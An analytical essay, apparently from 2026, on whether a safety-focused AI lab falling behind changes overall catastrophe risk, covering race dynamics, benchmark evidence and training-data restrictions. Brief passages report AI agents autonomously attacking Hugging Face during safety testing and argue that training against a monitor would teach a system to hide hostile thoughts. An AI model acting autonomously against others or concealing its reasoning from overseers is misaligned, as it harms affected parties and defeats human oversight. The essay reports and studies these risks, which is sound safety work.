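A lab can adopt both practices, publishing a framework and hosting an evaluator, while training its next model as fast as before. Sceptics say that other labs stop copying safety practices once those practices would slow them down. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complained that the 2023 statement did not address anyone's incentives or explain why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as a warning. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, the company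 hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died.

OpenAI's lobbying fits this pattern. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts, as Axios reported just before Altman made his pledge. A company can quietly narrow a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, but not a legal duty.

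Defenders of the careful lab have two replies. The first is that some safety work is also commercially worthwhile. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both better behaved and more useful. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that results like this would lead other developers to invest more in safety. Rivals will copy such methods without persuasion because they are useful, but for the same reason they might well have found them without the careful lab.

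The other reply is that voluntary practice makes laws easier to pass, because companies will find it harder to call a rule unworkable when a competitor at the frontier already follows it. Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of self-improvement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that such rules would burden newcomers and protect incumbents like Anthropic. That may be true, but the rules could still make the incumbents safer.

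This second reply is stronger, but anyone who makes it largely accepts the sceptics' point that a lab's example alone spreads only the practices that are easy to adopt, and that governments must require the rest. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a rival will sometimes accept a delay for safety, though there is no evidence that Anthropic influenced the decision. Until there are laws, the easy practices would have to reduce rivals' hazard by about a tenth to justify the lab's presence in the invented example. Embedded evaluators might achieve that if they catch dangerous behaviour early, given that one of Anthropic's own breaches went unnoticed from January to August. The arrangement is only a few months old, so it is too soon to know.

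## The view that one lab's stall changes little, and where the three views part

The first two views both treat a safety-focused lab as important, either as a danger or as a protection. A third group doubts that any one lab matters so much. Some think rivals would soon do whatever the stalled lab would have done. Others think an ordinary place at the frontier would not have let a careful lab prevent a catastrophe, so the world loses little if the lab falls behind.

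### Rivals fill the gap

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made the replacement argument in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He imagined a much bigger loss than one lab's stall, in which everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous refuses to have anything to do with AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. If only Anthropic withdrew, he thought its competitors would be delighted.

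In his example, progress slows slightly because people stop working on capabilities. A stall may not cause even that slowdown, since the lab's engineers can take jobs with its rivals.

Karnofsky still thinks the mass departure would be bad on balance, because a frontier lab can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. Rivals may replace a lab's products without being as cautious. Anyone who thinks a stall changes little must therefore also believe that rivals would do the safety work or that it wasn't achieving much. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, which gives him some incentive to believe it isn't making the race worse.

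His argument depends on rivals wanting to race. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because too many developers either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. That claim was easier to defend in 2025, before the July 2026 statement on pacing automated AI research. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, counts about 1,337 signatories, including senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Willison (2026) summarises their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with research that AI is speeding up. People who complain of this pressure might slow down a little if it eased, though OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other.

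Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith compared the AI industry with and without the company. He felt worse about the industry without it, though he was less sure than he would have liked that the company's overall effect was good. His doubt gives only limited support to the third view, because a lab can have large good and bad effects that nearly cancel, and then a modest change in either would matter a lot.

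### A lead large enough to use

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, give a different reason to expect little from an ordinary careful lab. They expect the first developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, to run into problems that force them to stop and rebuild large parts of the system. A lab can safely stop only if nobody less careful is about to overtake it.

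Soares listed such problems in 2017, in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. The developers might want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but find its thoughts too opaque to classify. They might discover that its goals differ from theirs and have no way to change them except by training on data they don't have. Or the system might be so easy to trick or blackmail that they need months to harden it before they can use it. Soares later warned that the list was too optimistic. He expected developers to detect hostile thoughts in a system and not know how to remove them. Training against the detector, he thought, would mostly teach the system to hide them.

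A lab therefore needs other advantages besides good intentions. In the context added to the list, Soares and Yudkowsky's conditions include a lead of over a year, enough secrecy and security to keep it, and years of earlier work on kinds of AI that are easier to align. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, also written in 2017, requires a longer lead, two years, for resources to count as adequate. He expected that for at least a year the system could destroy the world if somebody removed its safeguards, but would not yet be safe enough to use for stopping other dangerous projects. He thought that if the main ideas leaked during that time, a careless group might need only a tenth of the labour to build an unsafe version. He also wanted trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and a technical lead with a deep understanding of alignment. He thought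 no project met the standard.

No lab seems to meet Soares's conditions in late 2026 either. Among released models, Anthropic's lead is narrow, a few months at most. Anthropic keeps some research secret, but its main products are large neural networks of roughly the opaque kind that worried Soares. If his conditions are right, Anthropic is an ordinary competitor, so a stall there would not take away the world's best hope.

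One objection to this conclusion is that a small lead could grow. If AI increasingly does the research, the lab with the best AI might pull away from the others, and a stall would then remove a candidate for the long lead that Soares wants. Another objection is that the lead need not be so long. Karnofsky thinks relatively simple measures might be enough to get useful work out of AI at around human level, and that even a few months of it could yield "millions of person-years" of work, including on alignment. On his assumptions, a careful lab three months ahead might achieve a great deal. Soares and Yudkowsky would reply that nobody could trust the results. Their conditions date from 2017, before modern language models. These models are more useful for research than either man could have known then, but it remains unclear whether they are easier to align.

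### How others adjust

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some writers on AI safety argued that people should judge safety work by how others adjust to it. An AI company has commercial reasons to prevent accidents, which damage its reputation and invite lawsuits. It will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a careful lab gives away useful safety methods, its rivals can spend less on inventing their own. If the lab stalls and stops supplying them, its rivals have a reason to spend more.

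On this argument, losing the lab's research does less harm than the quality of that research would suggest. The exception is work that rivals wouldn't replace because no company has a commercial reason to do it, such as ambitious alignment research that may pay off only for much more capable systems, or methods for verifying an international treaty.

A similar adjustment happens through warning signs, meaning visible incidents that fall short of catastrophe. Warning signs make companies and governments take more care, which leads to fewer incidents, and then people relax. A lab that helps its rivals avoid small accidents may therefore delay the alarm that would have made them more careful. By the same reasoning, its stall might lead to more accidents at first and more caution afterwards.

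The events of 2026 give this some support. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the models in the attack on Hugging Face acted autonomously during safety testing. Fortune (2026) reports that this and other incidents "spooked the industry", and that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern. Anthropic also began searching its own test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure, so one company's accident did lead a competitor to look harder for accidents of its own.

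Soares doubts that governments learn in the same way. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run. He had hoped it would lead to a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities to study them. Few economic interests defend that research, yet he saw almost no progress towards a ban after the pandemic killed tens of millions. Restraining AI would be far harder because so much money depends on it. Readers of the post answered that governments had acted on the Y2K bug and on terrorism after 9/11, and one suggested that a warning might persuade the leading labs to slow down even if policy didn't change. The pauses of 2026 lend that suggestion some support, but they were short, and OpenAI returned with a stronger model in November.

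People also have to see a warning sign and understand it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* claims that several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Companies may not have to tell anyone about an incident. LawAI finds it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach triggered mandatory disclosure under existing incident-reporting laws, even though California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "critical safety incidents". A stall could make warnings more common, but it could also make them rarer, because it might remove a lab that searches for its own failures and publishes them.

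The adjustment also stops working once AI systems can take over, because the first clear sign of danger might be the catastrophe itself. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for accidents like those of 2026, but much less so for the later systems that most worry people on all sides.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these claims interact. If the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) is *H*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

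Suppose a careful lab has a cumulative hazard of 0.02 and its two rivals have 0.06 each. All the numbers in this example are invented. The total hazard is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.14, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.14), or 13.1%.

When the careful lab stalls, its own hazard falls to zero. The rivals have one fewer competitor and slow down slightly, which cuts their combined hazard by 5%, from 0.12 to 0.114. The 5% already accounts for any chips and staff they take over from the stalled lab. But the rivals also lose the lab's safety spillover, the reduction in their risk that came from its research, example and trained staff.

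If the spillover had been cutting their hazard by 10%, their hazard was 90% of what it would have been without the spillover. Dividing by 0.90 therefore gives the hazard without the spillover. For a 25% cut, the divisor is 0.75.

| | Lab keeps pace | Lab stalls, 10% spillover lost | Lab stalls, 25% spillover lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab's hazard | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivals' hazard | 0.12 | 0.114 ÷ 0.90 = 0.127 | 0.114 ÷ 0.75 = 0.152 |
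| Total hazard | 0.14 | 0.127 | 0.152 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 13.1% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The stall makes the world safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. It makes no difference if the spillover *s* is about 19%, the solution to 0.114 ÷ (1 − *s*) = 0.14.

Either way, the chance of catastrophe changes by about one percentage point. That is small compared with the roughly 12% risk that remains whatever the lab does, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, a one-point change would amount to about 80 million expected deaths. Someone who says that a stall hardly matters should therefore mean that its effects nearly cancel out or are much smaller than one percentage point.

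Soares and Yudkowsky would object to the starting point because they expect disaster by default. If the total hazard were 5 instead of 0.14, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.3%, and the same proportional changes would only move it to 98.9% or 99.6%. At that level of danger, modest improvements at several labs barely help, which is why MIRI, in its version of the third view, asks for a very different kind of lab.

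### Where the views part

The three views differ first on whether rivals continue. People who fear a stall and people who think it changes little both expect the rivals to carry on. Those who would welcome a stall can agree, but their case is much stronger if some of the rivals' funding disappears. If the stall frightened investors enough to halve the rivals' hazard, to 0.06, the chance of catastrophe would be 7.7%, even after the loss of a 25% spillover.

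The views also differ on how a stall changes rivals' speed. If the rivals didn't slow down, the break-even spillover would fall from 19% to 14%. If they absorbed enough of the lab's resources to raise their hazard by 5%, the break-even would fall to 10%. The example assumes the rivals' response, whereas formal race models derive it from each developer's incentives.

The views probably disagree most about the size of the spillover, which nobody has reliably estimated. Amodei's race to the top implies that it is substantial. Critics who see Anthropic as an ordinary competitor would put it near zero, or below zero if the lab mainly speeds others up. The adjustment argument implies that it is smaller than it looks, because rivals would have done some of the same work themselves.

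The last disagreement is whether the spillover continues after the stall. The calculation assumes that all of it disappears, which overstates the loss. If rivals kept half of the benefit, the break-even would rise from 19% to about 31%, and if they kept all of it, the stall would lower the risk to 10.8%. A training method that rivals have already adopted keeps working after the lab that invented it falls behind, but the pressure on rivals to match that lab's standards fades. People who value a careful lab mainly for its published research therefore have less reason to worry about a stall than people who value it as a competitor.

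## Telling one lab's stall from a field-wide wall

Those calculations assumed that rivals can keep improving their models. They may not be able to if the lab has run into a field-wide wall, a slowdown that affects every leading developer because a shared method or input has stopped yielding gains. While a wall lasts, nobody's new models are much more dangerous than the old ones, so safety researchers and governments gain time. When one lab stalls alone, its rivals can keep improving at their usual pace, so the stall provides extra time only if it slows them down. It therefore makes sense to establish which kind of stall has occurred before arguing about spillovers.

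A field-wide wall doesn't remove the danger from existing models, and chips may accumulate until progress resumes. But a government that mistakes one lab's stall for a wall may delay rules it needs soon. If the whole field has stalled and a lab thinks it alone has failed, it may drop precautions to catch rivals who aren't advancing either. Outsiders shouldn't rely on a stalled lab's own explanation, because investors will forgive an industry-wide slowdown more readily than one company's failure, which gives the lab a reason to blame a wall.

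### Turning a score gap into months

The most direct signal is whether rivals' benchmark scores keep rising. A single benchmark is a poor measure of this because the best models soon get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score, and Epoch AI statistically estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

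According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A lab that trails by 5 points is about four months behind at the newer rate, but would have been more than seven months behind at the older one. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to August 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, at which a 5-point gap is still about four months.

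Small gaps between scores mean little. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in that analysis, but its 90% interval ran from 159 to 166, a range equal to about half a year of progress. Scores also shift when Epoch refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 in an earlier edition to 153.06 in the later one.

Other indexes can give different results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set an ECI record of 166 in September 2026, four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two models performed about equally on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Someone who followed only that index would have missed more than three months of progress on the ECI. Even within the ECI, Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software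 engineering, so progress could stop in one area and continue in another.

### Leaders and followers

Changes in which model leads are easier to follow than scores. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and July 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

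When one model leads for a long time, it may be because that model is well ahead of the others, rather than because the field is stuck. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by only a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The measured frontier had barely moved in that time, which looked like a field-wide wall, but progress then sped up.

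Rapid turnover in the top model can also mislead, because a company often replaces its own model. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records in Epoch's series from September 2024 to June 2026, and only five of the 12 handovers moved the lead to a different company. A useful check is to remove the stalled lab's models and see whether the best remaining score still rises. Without OpenAI's models, the best score would have risen from about 145 at the end of March 2025 to 162 in June 2026. Without Anthropic's, the best score in August 2026 would have been 161.7 instead of 162.5, a difference of about three weeks. This check doesn't account for any effect a lab had on its rivals' speed.

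Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can help show whether the whole field has stalled. Their developers mostly follow the closed frontier. If closed models stopped improving and open-weight models kept their pace, a lag of six months, or 7 points, would disappear in about six months. A gap that stays the same while open-weight models improve suggests that closed models are still improving too.

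In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models 6–7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open model. The general lag may be somewhat shorter. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI in July, a little over four months after a closed model first passed that score in March.

The lag between open-weight and closed models can shrink for reasons other than a field-wide wall. Open-weight developers may learn from closed models' outputs, or closed labs may withhold their best systems. Epoch also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the lag look smaller than it is.

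### When several labs report the same failure

If labs with different staff, data and chips all have trouble with the same method, the method is a more likely cause than any one lab's management. Late in 2024, the press reported that larger runs of pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, had been disappointing at several leading labs. Many people had expected bigger runs to keep producing better models. Outsiders probably won't get much better warning of a field-wide wall than those reports.

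But OpenAI had already found another way to make progress. In September 2024 it had released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The best ECI score jumped from 130 to almost 137 in a day, and o1 reached 142.7 in December. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 139.7. GPT-4.5, the last model on Epoch's non-reasoning trend, scored 137.6 in February, about five points below o1.

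Even the older approach had not clearly stopped working. GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above the non-reasoning trend, which had been rising by 6 points a year. A training run can disappoint its funders and still produce the best model of its kind. The index can't show how much of the gain came from larger runs and how much from better data or later training.

The late-2024 reports were therefore evidence about pretraining but only weak evidence about the field as a whole. Leading developers now all rely on reasoning models. If that approach stopped yielding gains, they would probably all slow at once, and next time there may be no replacement on the market.

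It can also take a long time to date a change in pace. Epoch AI estimates that the index accelerated in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, while growth in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, sped up in October. Epoch acknowledges that its work on detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, though real accelerations may be more gradual. A slowdown would be no easier to date, so a wall might exist for many months before anyone could demonstrate it.

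### Chips and power

A field-wide wall could also come from a shortage of something every lab needs. If chip factories or power stations couldn't keep up with demand, all the leading developers would have to slow down, and outsiders might first see the shortage in sales and construction figures.

There was no sign of this in late 2026. According to Epoch, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The manufacturer Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's TPU chips, measured by computing power, between the second and third quarters of 2026.

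Input figures are a loose guide to capability, though. New computing capacity grew faster during the surge of 2023, when GPT-4 led the index almost unchallenged, than after 2024, when scores rose faster. Companies can also use new chips to serve customers instead of training better models. In a shortage, the lab with the least money may lose its chips first, so a shared limit could at first look like one lab's stall.

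### Meta's stall

Meta is the clearest recent example of a large developer that fell behind while the field advanced. Its case shows what a stall looks like on the index, but not whether caution causes stalls, because Meta is not a safety-focused lab.

In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was one point behind the leader. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, which was 11.6 points behind the 144.6 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had just scored. At the average pace of 14 points a year, that gap represents a lag of about ten months. But the frontier had first passed 133 in September 2024, less than seven months before Maverick. The two estimates differ because o1-mini had moved the frontier so far in one day. Dividing a gap by the average pace works well only when progress is fairly smooth.

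After Maverick, Epoch's table lists no Meta model until Muse Spark in April 2026. In that year, rivals set eight records and raised the best score from 144.6 to 158.6, almost exactly the usual 14 points. Anyone following OpenAI and Google would have seen progress within ten days of Maverick's release, when OpenAI's o3 came out with a score of 147.1. Someone who looked only at Meta might have thought that large language models had no room left to improve.

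Muse Spark scored 152.6, a gain of 19.5 points over Maverick, which left Meta about five months behind the leaders. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 was about six months behind. So a wealthy lab can recover from a stall, perhaps partly because its rivals have shown which methods work, but it may remain behind the leaders. Meta's stall did not visibly slow the other labs. This mildly supports the view that one lab's stall changes little, though Meta was not a lab whose safety standards others felt obliged to match.

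### A Bayesian example

An observer can combine a prior belief about a field-wide wall with evidence of whether rivals then set records. Assume that the chance of a wall in any given half-year is 10%, and that the chance of no rival setting a record in those six months is 80% if there is a wall and 5% if there isn't.

Of 1,000 such half-years, 100 would have a wall, and 80 of those would pass without a record. Of the 900 without a wall, 45 would also pass without a record. So 80 of the 125 half-years without a record would have a wall, and six months without a record should raise the observer's estimate of a wall from 10% to 64%. The other 875 half-years would each have at least one record, and only 20 of them would have a wall, so a single record lowers the estimate to about 2%.

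A new record is strong evidence against a wall here because the example assumes that records are rare under one. The absence of a record leaves more doubt because walls are uncommon. The 5% chance of seeing no record without a wall may also be too low. Of the seven half-years from GPT-4's release to September 2026, one passed without a new ECI record from any developer, and no wall followed. Seven is a tiny sample, but using a rate of one in seven would cut the estimated probability of a wall after a period with no record from 64% to 38%.

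| Assumptions | Chance of a wall after six silent months | Chance of a wall after a record |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 64% | 2.3% |
| Silence is 14% likely without a wall | 38% | 2.5% |
| Silence is 30% likely without a wall | 23% | 3.1% |
| A record is 60% likely under a wall, not 20% | 47% | 6.6% |

The last row is included because a wall may be a sharp slowdown rather than a complete stop. After GPT-4, nine models set new highs on Epoch's non-reasoning trend, even though the trend rose by only 6 points a year. A stricter test would measure how far the best score has moved. At the recent pace it should rise by about 7 points in six months, so beating the record once by half a point would still be consistent with a sharp slowdown.

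### Secrecy and saturated benchmarks

Because labs keep secrets, a lack of announcements is weaker evidence of a stall, as in the table's third row. A lab may have a stronger model and keep it for its own researchers, or shelve it as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If several labs paused together, as Amodei has proposed, announcements might stop even though no lab had hit a technical obstacle. Such a pause would also give the world more time, but the labs could end it whenever they chose. Companies rarely publish their failed training runs, so outsiders may learn late that several labs have had the same trouble.

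People with inside access can see more. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is good evidence against a wall there, but it covers only one company, and the public has to trust METR's reading of confidential data.

Saturation has a similar effect, because a test that models have nearly mastered can't measure much further progress. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is an unusually clear example because its organisers report results with two different harnesses (the software that feeds a model its task and manages its notes). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% and 100%, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI's score therefore rose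 by 7.6 percentage points with the standard harness but only 0.1 points with the other, where the earlier model had already nearly reached the maximum.

The ECI is less exposed to this because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones fill up. But if developers train towards those benchmarks, the index may keep rising after real usefulness has levelled off. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two that top the ECI, all fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's work. Thezvi also found most users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra negative, despite its scores. These results are a reason to repeat such tests on each new generation, but they don't show that usefulness has stopped improving, since a model can get much better and still fall short of a good employee.

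### The record in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is strongly against a field-wide wall. The ECI record rose in February, March, April, June and September. Progress was still on trend in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June, had projected a best score of 165 to 166 for that month.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the Artificial Analysis index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google was advancing too, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, called its later Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement, though still overrated. Because three companies were improving their models within weeks of one another, a safety-focused lab that stalled in 2026 could not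 plausibly have attributed its stall to a field-wide wall, and its stall alone would not have given anyone much extra time.

Progress could still hit a wall in 2027, because a record set in November is evidence only about the methods that produced it. Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a new record. A new record near the bottom of that range would be an early hint of a slowdown, and several in a row would be hard to dismiss.

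## Training data restricted on ethical grounds

If a lab stalls while its rivals are still setting records, the problem lies in its own choices or resources. Refusing to train on certain material might be one such choice.

A lab can train only on text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse the work. It can use the open web but leave out sites whose owners object, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated crawlers may visit. Or it can remove material that might help someone cause mass harm, such as detailed pathogen biology. The first two restrictions protect authors and publishers, and only the third directly reduces the danger from the lab's own models. A lab that fell behind out of respect for copyright would therefore have given up capability for a reason unrelated to catastrophic risk.

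These restrictions reduce capability in different ways. Openly licensed text is scarce, so a lab that trains only on it soon has to repeat documents. Much of it is also old, because US copyright still covers most books published after 1928, or specialised, such as patents and court records. Opt-outs remove less text, but many come from news, science and health publishers, so a model may know less about science, health or recent events. Removing pathogen biology should take out very little text, but it may also remove useful medical information.

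### Openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, which they believed was the largest such collection. It includes research papers, code, government documents and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation, and sources where someone other than the copyright holder might have attached the licence. They also avoided text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce freely licensed output.

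The researchers compared the quality of different collections by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every benchmark. Compared with the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web text, it did better on academic exam questions but worse on most other tests. It was significantly worse at everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs and little writing about hobbies or sport.

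Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat others of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks and was especially good at code. But those competitors dated from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since used much longer training runs. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, outscored Comma on most benchmarks.

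The Comma runs were already short of text. For the 2-trillion-token run, the researchers roughly doubled the number of passes through the same mixture, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times. They warn that this much repetition may bring diminishing returns. At about four bytes of English per token, the full 8-terabyte dataset contains about 2 trillion tokens before filtering. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion would take about 18 passes through the whole dataset, including its patents.

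A rich lab could avoid part of this problem by buying licences, but Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

### Website opt-outs

Honouring opt-outs has a much smaller effect on performance. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started from a collection of educational web pages and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when the page was collected. This removed 8% of the tokens. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the filtered one, using 100 billion tokens each. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the filtered collection averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%.

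The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which it scored 57.5% and the non-compliant model scored 52.2%. Each question has two options, so guessing earns about 50%. Without Winogrande, the non-compliant model would lead by 0.3 points, and neither lead means much.

The compliant model's losses were clearer on facts drawn from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to mislead it. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a compliant model on 1.6 trillion tokens, then restored some of the excluded sites for a final 100 billion. Restoring medical sites raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a mixed set of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news sites or mathematics and science sites brought no consistent gain on the matching tests.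 But the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and each of the other groups roughly 1 billion, so volume may explain part of the difference.

Also removing news publishers had little effect on scores. The researchers removed 1,158 of them, which took out about another 4% of the tokens, and the general average was 42.6%. Scores on political claims and on facts that change over time did not fall. The researchers think other sites had republished much of the news.

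Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times page. Filtering removed only about a quarter of this overlap, leaving 0.267%, which should worry publishers. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that rights holders do not always control the robots.txt file of the site that carries their work. Honouring opt-outs may do little to reduce model capability, partly because opt-outs protect authors so imperfectly, and a rule that protected authors better would probably reduce it more.

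### Compliance at a larger scale

A Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre has applied opt-outs to much larger models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, over seven times as many as in Comma's longer run. The team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest web domains and applied the opt-outs in them to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

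When Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) extended the Apertus models to images in *Apertus 1.5*, they treated a site's pages as usable if it had no robots.txt file available. They considered accepting pages only from domains in their robots.txt database, but that would have discarded about 96% of one large collection. Instead, they removed only the domains known to have refused, which discarded about 2%.

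Apertus 1.5 came out in October 2026 and keeps the original data rules. The table gives some of its scores in per cent. Every model answered directly, without reasoning at length first. OLMo 3.1 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes its training data, and Gemma 4 is an open-weight model from Google.

| Benchmark | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
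|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic exam questions) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44.8 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 84.7 |

Apertus 1.5 trails Gemma 4 badly despite having more than twice as many parameters. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version compares better with its peers, and beats every model in its class, including open-weight ones, at following instructions.

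These comparisons can't isolate how much compliance lowers performance, because the models also differ in architecture, training budget and method. Comparing Apertus with its predecessor is more informative. Between the two versions, the 70B model's score on MATH-500 rose by almost 30 points under the same data rules, which closed nearly half of the 62-point gap between Apertus 1.0 and Gemma 4.

Some of the remaining gap is probably due to limited resources. Xu and colleagues gave the 70B model half of its planned additional training, to free computing power for their next project, and its reinforcement learning run lasted only 180 steps. The smaller model's scores were still rising when its run ended. Apertus is furthest behind on contest mathematics, where long reasoning helps. Even when allowed to reason at length, the 70B model scored 21.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition,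 against 78.8% for OLMo 3.1.

Xu and colleagues also used models made under other rules, whose developers may not have honoured opt-outs. They used Alibaba's Qwen models to judge answers during training, and drew example answers for the 70B model from a pool of 24 models. A frontier lab has fewer models stronger than its own to learn from, though it can use its own earlier ones.

### Hazardous material

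Respecting copyright does not remove dangerous knowledge. The Apertus text filters target personal data and toxic language. WMDP tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Xu and colleagues treat a higher score on it as better.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that removing biological-threat material from the data before training gives open-weight models safeguards that are hard to undo. Methods applied after training typically fail to remove the unwanted knowledge deeply, which matters because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep training it. The researchers worked with stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and, as a precaution, did not release their filtered dataset. They called for tests on larger models to see how the effects of filtering change with scale.

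Restricting training data on ethical grounds probably reduces general capability only slightly. In Fan and colleagues' longer experiment, restoring the medical sites changed medical scores by about two points and left scores on news and general science almost unchanged. Those sites were excluded for a different reason, but the result suggests that leaving out a narrow set of data mainly affects knowledge of the subject it covers.

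The disadvantage of restricting data could grow as models improve. A capable model may be able to work out a missing fact from the surrounding science, so a lab that wanted to prevent this would have to remove more of that science. The lab might then lose customers in medicine and drug research, and its models might become less useful for defending against the biological threats it was trying to prevent. Its models would still be competitive in programming and most office work.

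### What small models cannot show

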